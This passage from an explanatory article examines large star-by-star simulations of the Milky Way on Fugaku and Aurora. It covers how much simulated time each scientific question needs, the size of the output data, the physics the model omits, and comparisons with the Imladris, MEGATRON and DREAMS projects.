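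The team appears to have planned for steps shorter than 2,000 simulated years. According to the RIKEN slides, a complete run would take six months or less if every step took under 10 seconds to compute. Six months is enough for about 1.6 million 10-second steps, three times as many as a billion years requires at 2,000 years per step. If the planned simulation covers a billion years, each step would be about 630 years long. With 5.4 trillion particles and 37 seconds of computing per step, the same number of steps would take nearly two years.

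## Turning a performance run into a study of the Milky Way

Measuring a code's speed takes only a few time steps, because with a fixed step each one takes about as long to compute as the last, but studying a galaxy takes tens or hundreds of thousands. For that reason, Bédorf and colleagues used two models in 2014. They ran 242 billion particles on Titan to measure peak speed and 51 billion on the Swiss supercomputer Piz Daint to study the galaxy. The second run covered six billion years, long enough for a central bar and spiral arms to form. Even 51 billion particles was an unusually large number. Hirashima and colleagues note that scientific papers based on such gas-free models use several billion in practice.

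### How much time the largest runs covered

The five steps of the 2025 run on Fugaku covered 10,000 years. The Sun orbits the centre of the galaxy about every 230 million years, according to the lecture abstract *Once Around the Milky Way*. In 10,000 years, the Sun moves about two parsecs, or less than a fiftieth of a degree around its orbit.

Neither AstroArts nor Gough says how much time the 5.4-trillion-particle run of 2026 simulated, but the speed on Aurora limits the plausible range. At about 37 seconds per step and 2,000 years per step, an hour of computing covers 190,000 years and a day covers 4.6 million. One orbit of the Sun around the galaxy would take 50 days on what is probably the whole machine, so the run almost certainly covered a small fraction of an orbit. Half an hour would have been enough for the first network predictions to return, whereas the 2025 run ended before any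 did.

A long run may also be slower per step than a short one. The model galaxy starts with a smooth gas disk, but the gas later collects into dense clouds and clusters that are harder to divide evenly among processors. A speed measured in the first few steps does not include any such slowdown.

### The 67-million-year run

The collaboration's earlier run with 3.4 billion particles covered far more time. AstroArts links to its video, titled "A Journey Through Our Galaxy, Star by Star, for 67 Million Years". Simulating 67 million years in 2,000-year steps would take 33,500 steps. At the Milky Way's estimated supernova rate, about 1.3 million massive stars would explode in that time.

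Whether the simulation is "star by star", as the title says, depends on the galaxy's mass. If the galaxy has the full mass of the Milky Way and the same proportions of particles as the 2025 model, each star or gas particle has about 66 solar masses. The simulation could then represent only newly formed massive stars individually. The team also has models with a tenth and a hundredth of the Milky Way's mass. With 3.4 billion particles, each star or gas particle in these models would have about 7 and 0.7 solar masses, respectively.

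AstroArts reports no measurements from this run, such as a star formation rate or an outflow. Such measurements would be hard to interpret anyway because the run covers so little time. A generation of massive stars can form and explode in that period, but the Sun would complete less than a third of its orbit around the galaxy. The simulated galaxy may also still be recovering from its artificial start when the run ends.

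In *IMLADRIS*, Smith (2026) describes that problem in simulations of small galaxies. When he switched on all the physics at once, the smooth gas disk cooled, collapsed and broke up. This usually set off a burst of star formation, and the supernovae that followed could badly disrupt the galaxy. He therefore let each galaxy settle gradually for 300 million simulated years before the main run began. On Aurora, settling a 5.4-trillion-particle galaxy for that long would take about 65 days before any usable results appeared.

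A method that needs less computing time is to let the galaxy settle with heavy particles and then split each one into many light ones. The large clouds and bubbles would already be in place, and only the fine structure would have to develop after the split. The team did something similar with its dwarf galaxy, taken from another group's finished simulation.

### How long a run each question needs

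A star-by-star model could help with several questions, which need very different amounts of time. The table gives a rough estimate of the minimum time for each, counted after the galaxy has settled. The last two columns use the speed measured on Aurora and a 2,000-year step. That step is doubtful for the largest model because its gas particles may be too light for it.

| Question | Simulated time (million years) | Gas particle mass (solar masses) | Aurora time, 300 billion particles | Aurora time, 5.4 trillion particles |
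|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one supernova affects star formation nearby | 10 | About 1 | 3 hours | 2 days |
| How hot bubbles grow and merge | 50 | 20 or less | 14 hours | 11 days |
| How star clusters form and break up | 100 | About 1 | 1 day | 22 days |
| How much gas leaves the disk | 500 | 20 or less | 6 days | 110 days |
| How elements spread | 1,000 or more | Not well known | 12 days | 217 days |

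A single explosion needs the least simulated time because its shell slows down within about a million years, and a dense cloud then takes a few million more to form stars or disperse. The simulation has to resolve the blast inside the cloud, so Hirashima and colleagues call for a mass resolution of about one solar mass.

Hot bubbles take longer because many stars contribute to each one. In Smith's simulations, massive stars mostly explode between 8 and 35 million years after they form. Coarse particles both blur the bubbles and change them. At a resolution of 1,000 solar masses, the gas gathers into fewer, larger clumps, more of the supernovae occur in big clusters, and the bubbles are larger but only a few gas cells wide.

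Simulating star clusters accurately takes more than low-mass particles. Stars in a cluster gradually scatter one another in close encounters, and some escape. The galaxy code softens gravity at short distances, so it cannot follow these encounters accurately. Smith points out that star-by-star codes can use a specialised program to follow them. Fujii led a 2021 study that took this approach.

Measuring outflows requires a long simulation because gas moving at 100 km/s takes about 100 million years to reach a height of 10,000 parsecs, and it leaves in bursts that have to be averaged. Smith averaged over 900 million years. Near the disk, his results changed little when the particle mass increased from 2.5 to 20 solar masses: the star formation rate and the mass loading factor rose by a factor of 1.1, and the energy loading factor by 1.3. From 2.5 to 1,000 solar masses, the three rose by factors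 of 1.6, 2.7 and 4.8, respectively.

If the same limit applied to the Milky Way, measuring its outflow would require gas particles of 20 solar masses, or about 11 billion particles in all, 480 times fewer than the 2026 run used. The limit may well be stricter in the Milky Way, because Smith's galaxies have less dense gas and simulating a blast in dense gas requires finer particles. Even so, the best use of Aurora for this question is probably a long run with tens or hundreds of billions of particles.

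The spread of elements takes longest because some of them come from old stars. Type Ia supernovae, the explosions of white dwarfs, supply much of the iron. In Smith's model they begin 44 million years after a group of stars forms and continue beyond a billion years. A shorter run would give the gas too little iron compared with oxygen. New elements also need several rotations of the disk to mix.

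Smith's work also shows how to trace them by attaching markers to small parcels of gas. He followed some of the markers into a star of 22.8 solar masses, then out again when it exploded. SPH particles could serve as markers without extra work, as long as the network preserves each particle's identity and history when it replaces the gas.

### Storing and analysing the output

A snapshot records all the particles at one moment. Each position has three coordinates and each velocity three components, and a double-precision number takes eight bytes:

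$$5.4 \times 10^{12} \times 6 \times 8\ \text{bytes} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is about 260 terabytes. Identity numbers of eight bytes each add 43 terabytes. The gas also needs temperatures and chemical compositions. If there are 0.9 trillion gas particles and the code tracks 25 elements, as Smith's does, the compositions add another 90 terabytes in single precision.

A snapshot every million years, the interval Smith used, would produce 260 petabytes of positions and velocities over a billion years, more than the roughly 230 petabytes that Aurora's main storage system holds. *Large-scale dark matter simulations* (2021) gives about five petabytes for the whole output of Outer Rim, a cosmological simulation with a trillion particles. The Milky Way run would produce more than that in its first 20 snapshots.

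Moving the data is also slow. Sending one snapshot over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which is fast for a university, would take almost six hours, and sending a thousand would take eight months. Most astronomers would therefore have to analyse the data where it is stored. By contrast, a snapshot of the 3.4-billion-particle run takes about 160 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

Single precision would halve the size of each snapshot. It is accurate enough for maps and most statistics, although not for restarting the simulation. Much larger savings come from deciding in advance what to keep:

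- A list of every supernova, with its time, position and surrounding gas density. A billion years would produce about 19 million entries, which need only a few gigabytes.
- Frequent snapshots of a small region that moves with the galaxy's rotation. A patch 1,000 parsecs wide near the Sun's orbit would take roughly 60 gigabytes at the 2026 resolution.
- Star formation rates, outflows and maps that the code calculates during the run.
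- A few complete snapshots for questions that nobody thought of beforehand.

The drawback is that astronomers can't recover anything they chose not to save without repeating the run.

Cosmologists already have a way to share data on this scale. *OpenCosmo* describes a web portal where a user picks a simulation, a moment in cosmic history and a range of masses, then retrieves up to 100 million matching dark matter halos. Its first release offers the gravity-only companion to Frontier-E, and the version with gas is to follow. A single galaxy is harder to divide into separate objects because its clouds, bubbles and clusters merge and break up. The team would first have to decide what counts as a cloud, bubble or cluster, then find them all.

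Long runs also have to survive hardware failures. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* lists fault tolerance and reading and writing data among the five main challenges of Frontier-E. The usual protection is to save the simulation's complete state every few hours and restart from the last save after a failure. For the galaxy code, this state has to include the explosions waiting on the pool nodes, or each restart would lose up to 100,000 years of supernovae in dense gas.

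### What the model leaves out

The model starts with a finished, isolated galaxy, so no smaller galaxies fall into it and no fresh gas arrives from outside. The lack of fresh gas may be acceptable over a billion years. If there is one supernova for every 100 solar masses of new stars, the Milky Way's supernova rate implies that about two solar masses of stars form each year, which would use up a sixth of the model's gas in that time. But such a model cannot explain how the disk formed or why the oldest stars have the orbits they do.

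The missing surroundings also affect outflows, because gas leaving a real galaxy runs into the thin gas around it. The team's model has some gas in its halo, but not the continuing inflow from farther out. Smith's galaxies also lack realistic surrounding gas, and he advises caution about winds far from the disk.

Hirashima and colleagues describe a method that includes heating and cooling, star formation and supernovae within the galaxy. They do not describe modeling how starlight travels through the gas, or modeling stellar winds, magnetic fields or cosmic rays (fast charged particles, many of which come from supernova remnants). The 2026 code may include some of these.

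Radiation is probably the most serious omission because it changes the gas before the first star explodes. In Smith's model, which includes radiation and stellar winds, young stars clear away their birth clouds within a few million years. Supernovae then occur at densities from about 0.00001 to a few tens of atoms per cubic centimetre, most often near 0.001 and 0.1. The star-forming gas is far denser, up to 100,000 atoms per cubic centimetre.

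If the team added radiation and winds, the neural network might save less time than it does in a model without radiation. Many of the explosions now assigned to it would happen below its limit of one atom per cubic centimetre, so the main nodes would have to calculate them instead. These explosions would also be easier to calculate than those in dense gas. At 0.1 atoms per cubic centimetre, sound takes about 10,000 years to cross a heated particle of 0.75 solar masses, so a 2,000-year step is less of a problem. The network would still be useful in the Milky Way's denser regions.

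Leaving out radiation probably also makes the outflow too strong. Smith and co-workers found in 2021 that early feedback can suppress outflows by making supernovae less clustered.

Magnetic fields would be harder to add. The network would have to predict three more quantities, each with positive and negative values, so the present encoding would need six more cubes. Magnetic field lines also have no endpoints, and redrawing the gas particles at random would create some unless the code corrected the field afterwards. Smith leaves magnetic fields out too, although his code can calculate them.

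Cosmic rays don't suit the method because they spread too fast. At typical estimated rates, they would travel more than 100 parsecs in 100,000 years and be well outside the cube before the prediction returned. Smith uses a simpler approximation that ties their heating and ionisation of the gas to the local star formation rate, without following their movement. This approximation would work with the network, but it cannot show how cosmic rays push gas out of the disk.

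### Other ways to spend the computing time

Three recent projects made different choices about what to simulate in detail:

| Project | Galaxies | Finest gas detail | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirashima and colleagues, 2025 | One like the Milky Way | 0.75 solar masses | 10,000 years |
| Imladris | Small galaxies of $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ solar masses | 2.5 and 20 solar masses | 1 billion years |
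| MEGATRON | The region that becomes a Milky Way-like galaxy | About 1.5 parsecs | The first 0.6 or 2 billion years after the Big Bang |
| DREAMS | 1,024 with about the Milky Way's mass | 280,000 solar masses | From the early universe to today |

Imladris is the closest to the team's own approach. It simulates galaxies smaller than the Milky Way, which lets it include radiation and winds and run long enough to average the results over time. It can also run the same galaxy at many resolutions, which is how Smith found where the results stop changing. He compared his galaxies with the observed relation between gas and star formation, and all of them fit, even at the coarsest resolution. Agreement with that relation would therefore be weak evidence that a larger simulation models supernovae correctly.

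*MEGATRON* (Katz, Rey and colleagues, 2025) starts much earlier, with seven simulations of the small galaxies that would eventually merge into one like the Milky Way. The simulations calculate radiation together with the chemistry of the gas, without assuming that the chemistry has reached equilibrium. This lets them predict the light of early galaxies directly, and the resulting library of more than 175,000 spectra reproduces much of the variety that the James Webb Space Telescope has observed.

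This physics takes so much computation that the runs stop early in cosmic history. A companion paper on the first galaxies, *MEGATRON* (2025), describes four runs that end about 600 million years after the Big Bang. Another, led by Corentin Cadiou and also called *MEGATRON* (2025), describes three that reach about two billion years, with cells no smaller than about 30 parsecs and radiation in eight energy bands. None of these runs includes active black holes.

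Researchers can use these runs to study questions that they cannot study by starting with a ready-made disk. The faintest galaxies near the Milky Way all contain about the same proportion of iron, whatever their mass, and earlier simulations could not reproduce this. Lerner reports that in MEGATRON the pattern comes from explosions among the first generation of stars, which could produce more iron than other supernovae. But the simulations stop more than 11 billion years before the present, so they cannot show how supernovae affect today's disk.

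*The DREAMS Project* (Rose, Lisanti and colleagues, 2025) simulates many more galaxies in less detail. Each of its 1,024 galaxies has a different starting point and a different combination of five parameters. Two of these control the energy and speed of supernova-driven winds, one controls feedback from the central black hole, and two describe the universe as a whole. Comparing the galaxies shows how much the results depend on uncertain physics and how much on each galaxy's history.

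A galaxy's history strongly affects its present properties. The Milky Way merged with a smaller galaxy, Gaia-Sausage-Enceladus, billions of years ago. In DREAMS, galaxies with a similar merger form fewer stars today and have more compact disks. They still differ widely from one another, so Rose and colleagues conclude that matching this one event isn't enough to reproduce the Milky Way. A simulation of a single isolated galaxy can't measure this variation, however fine its resolution.

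The whole DREAMS suite with gas took 8.7 million CPU hours. By a rough count, that is less than half the core-hours the 2025 code needed on Fugaku to simulate one million years of one galaxy.

The two approaches could complement each other. DREAMS relies on an assumed strength for the winds that supernovae drive, and Rose and colleagues vary the wind energy by a factor of four in either direction because nobody knows the right value. A star-by-star simulation calculates the wind from individual explosions. A run of about 500 million years, with radiation included, could narrow that range for galaxies like the Milky Way. The DREAMS simulations, which take less computing, could then use the result across a thousand different histories.
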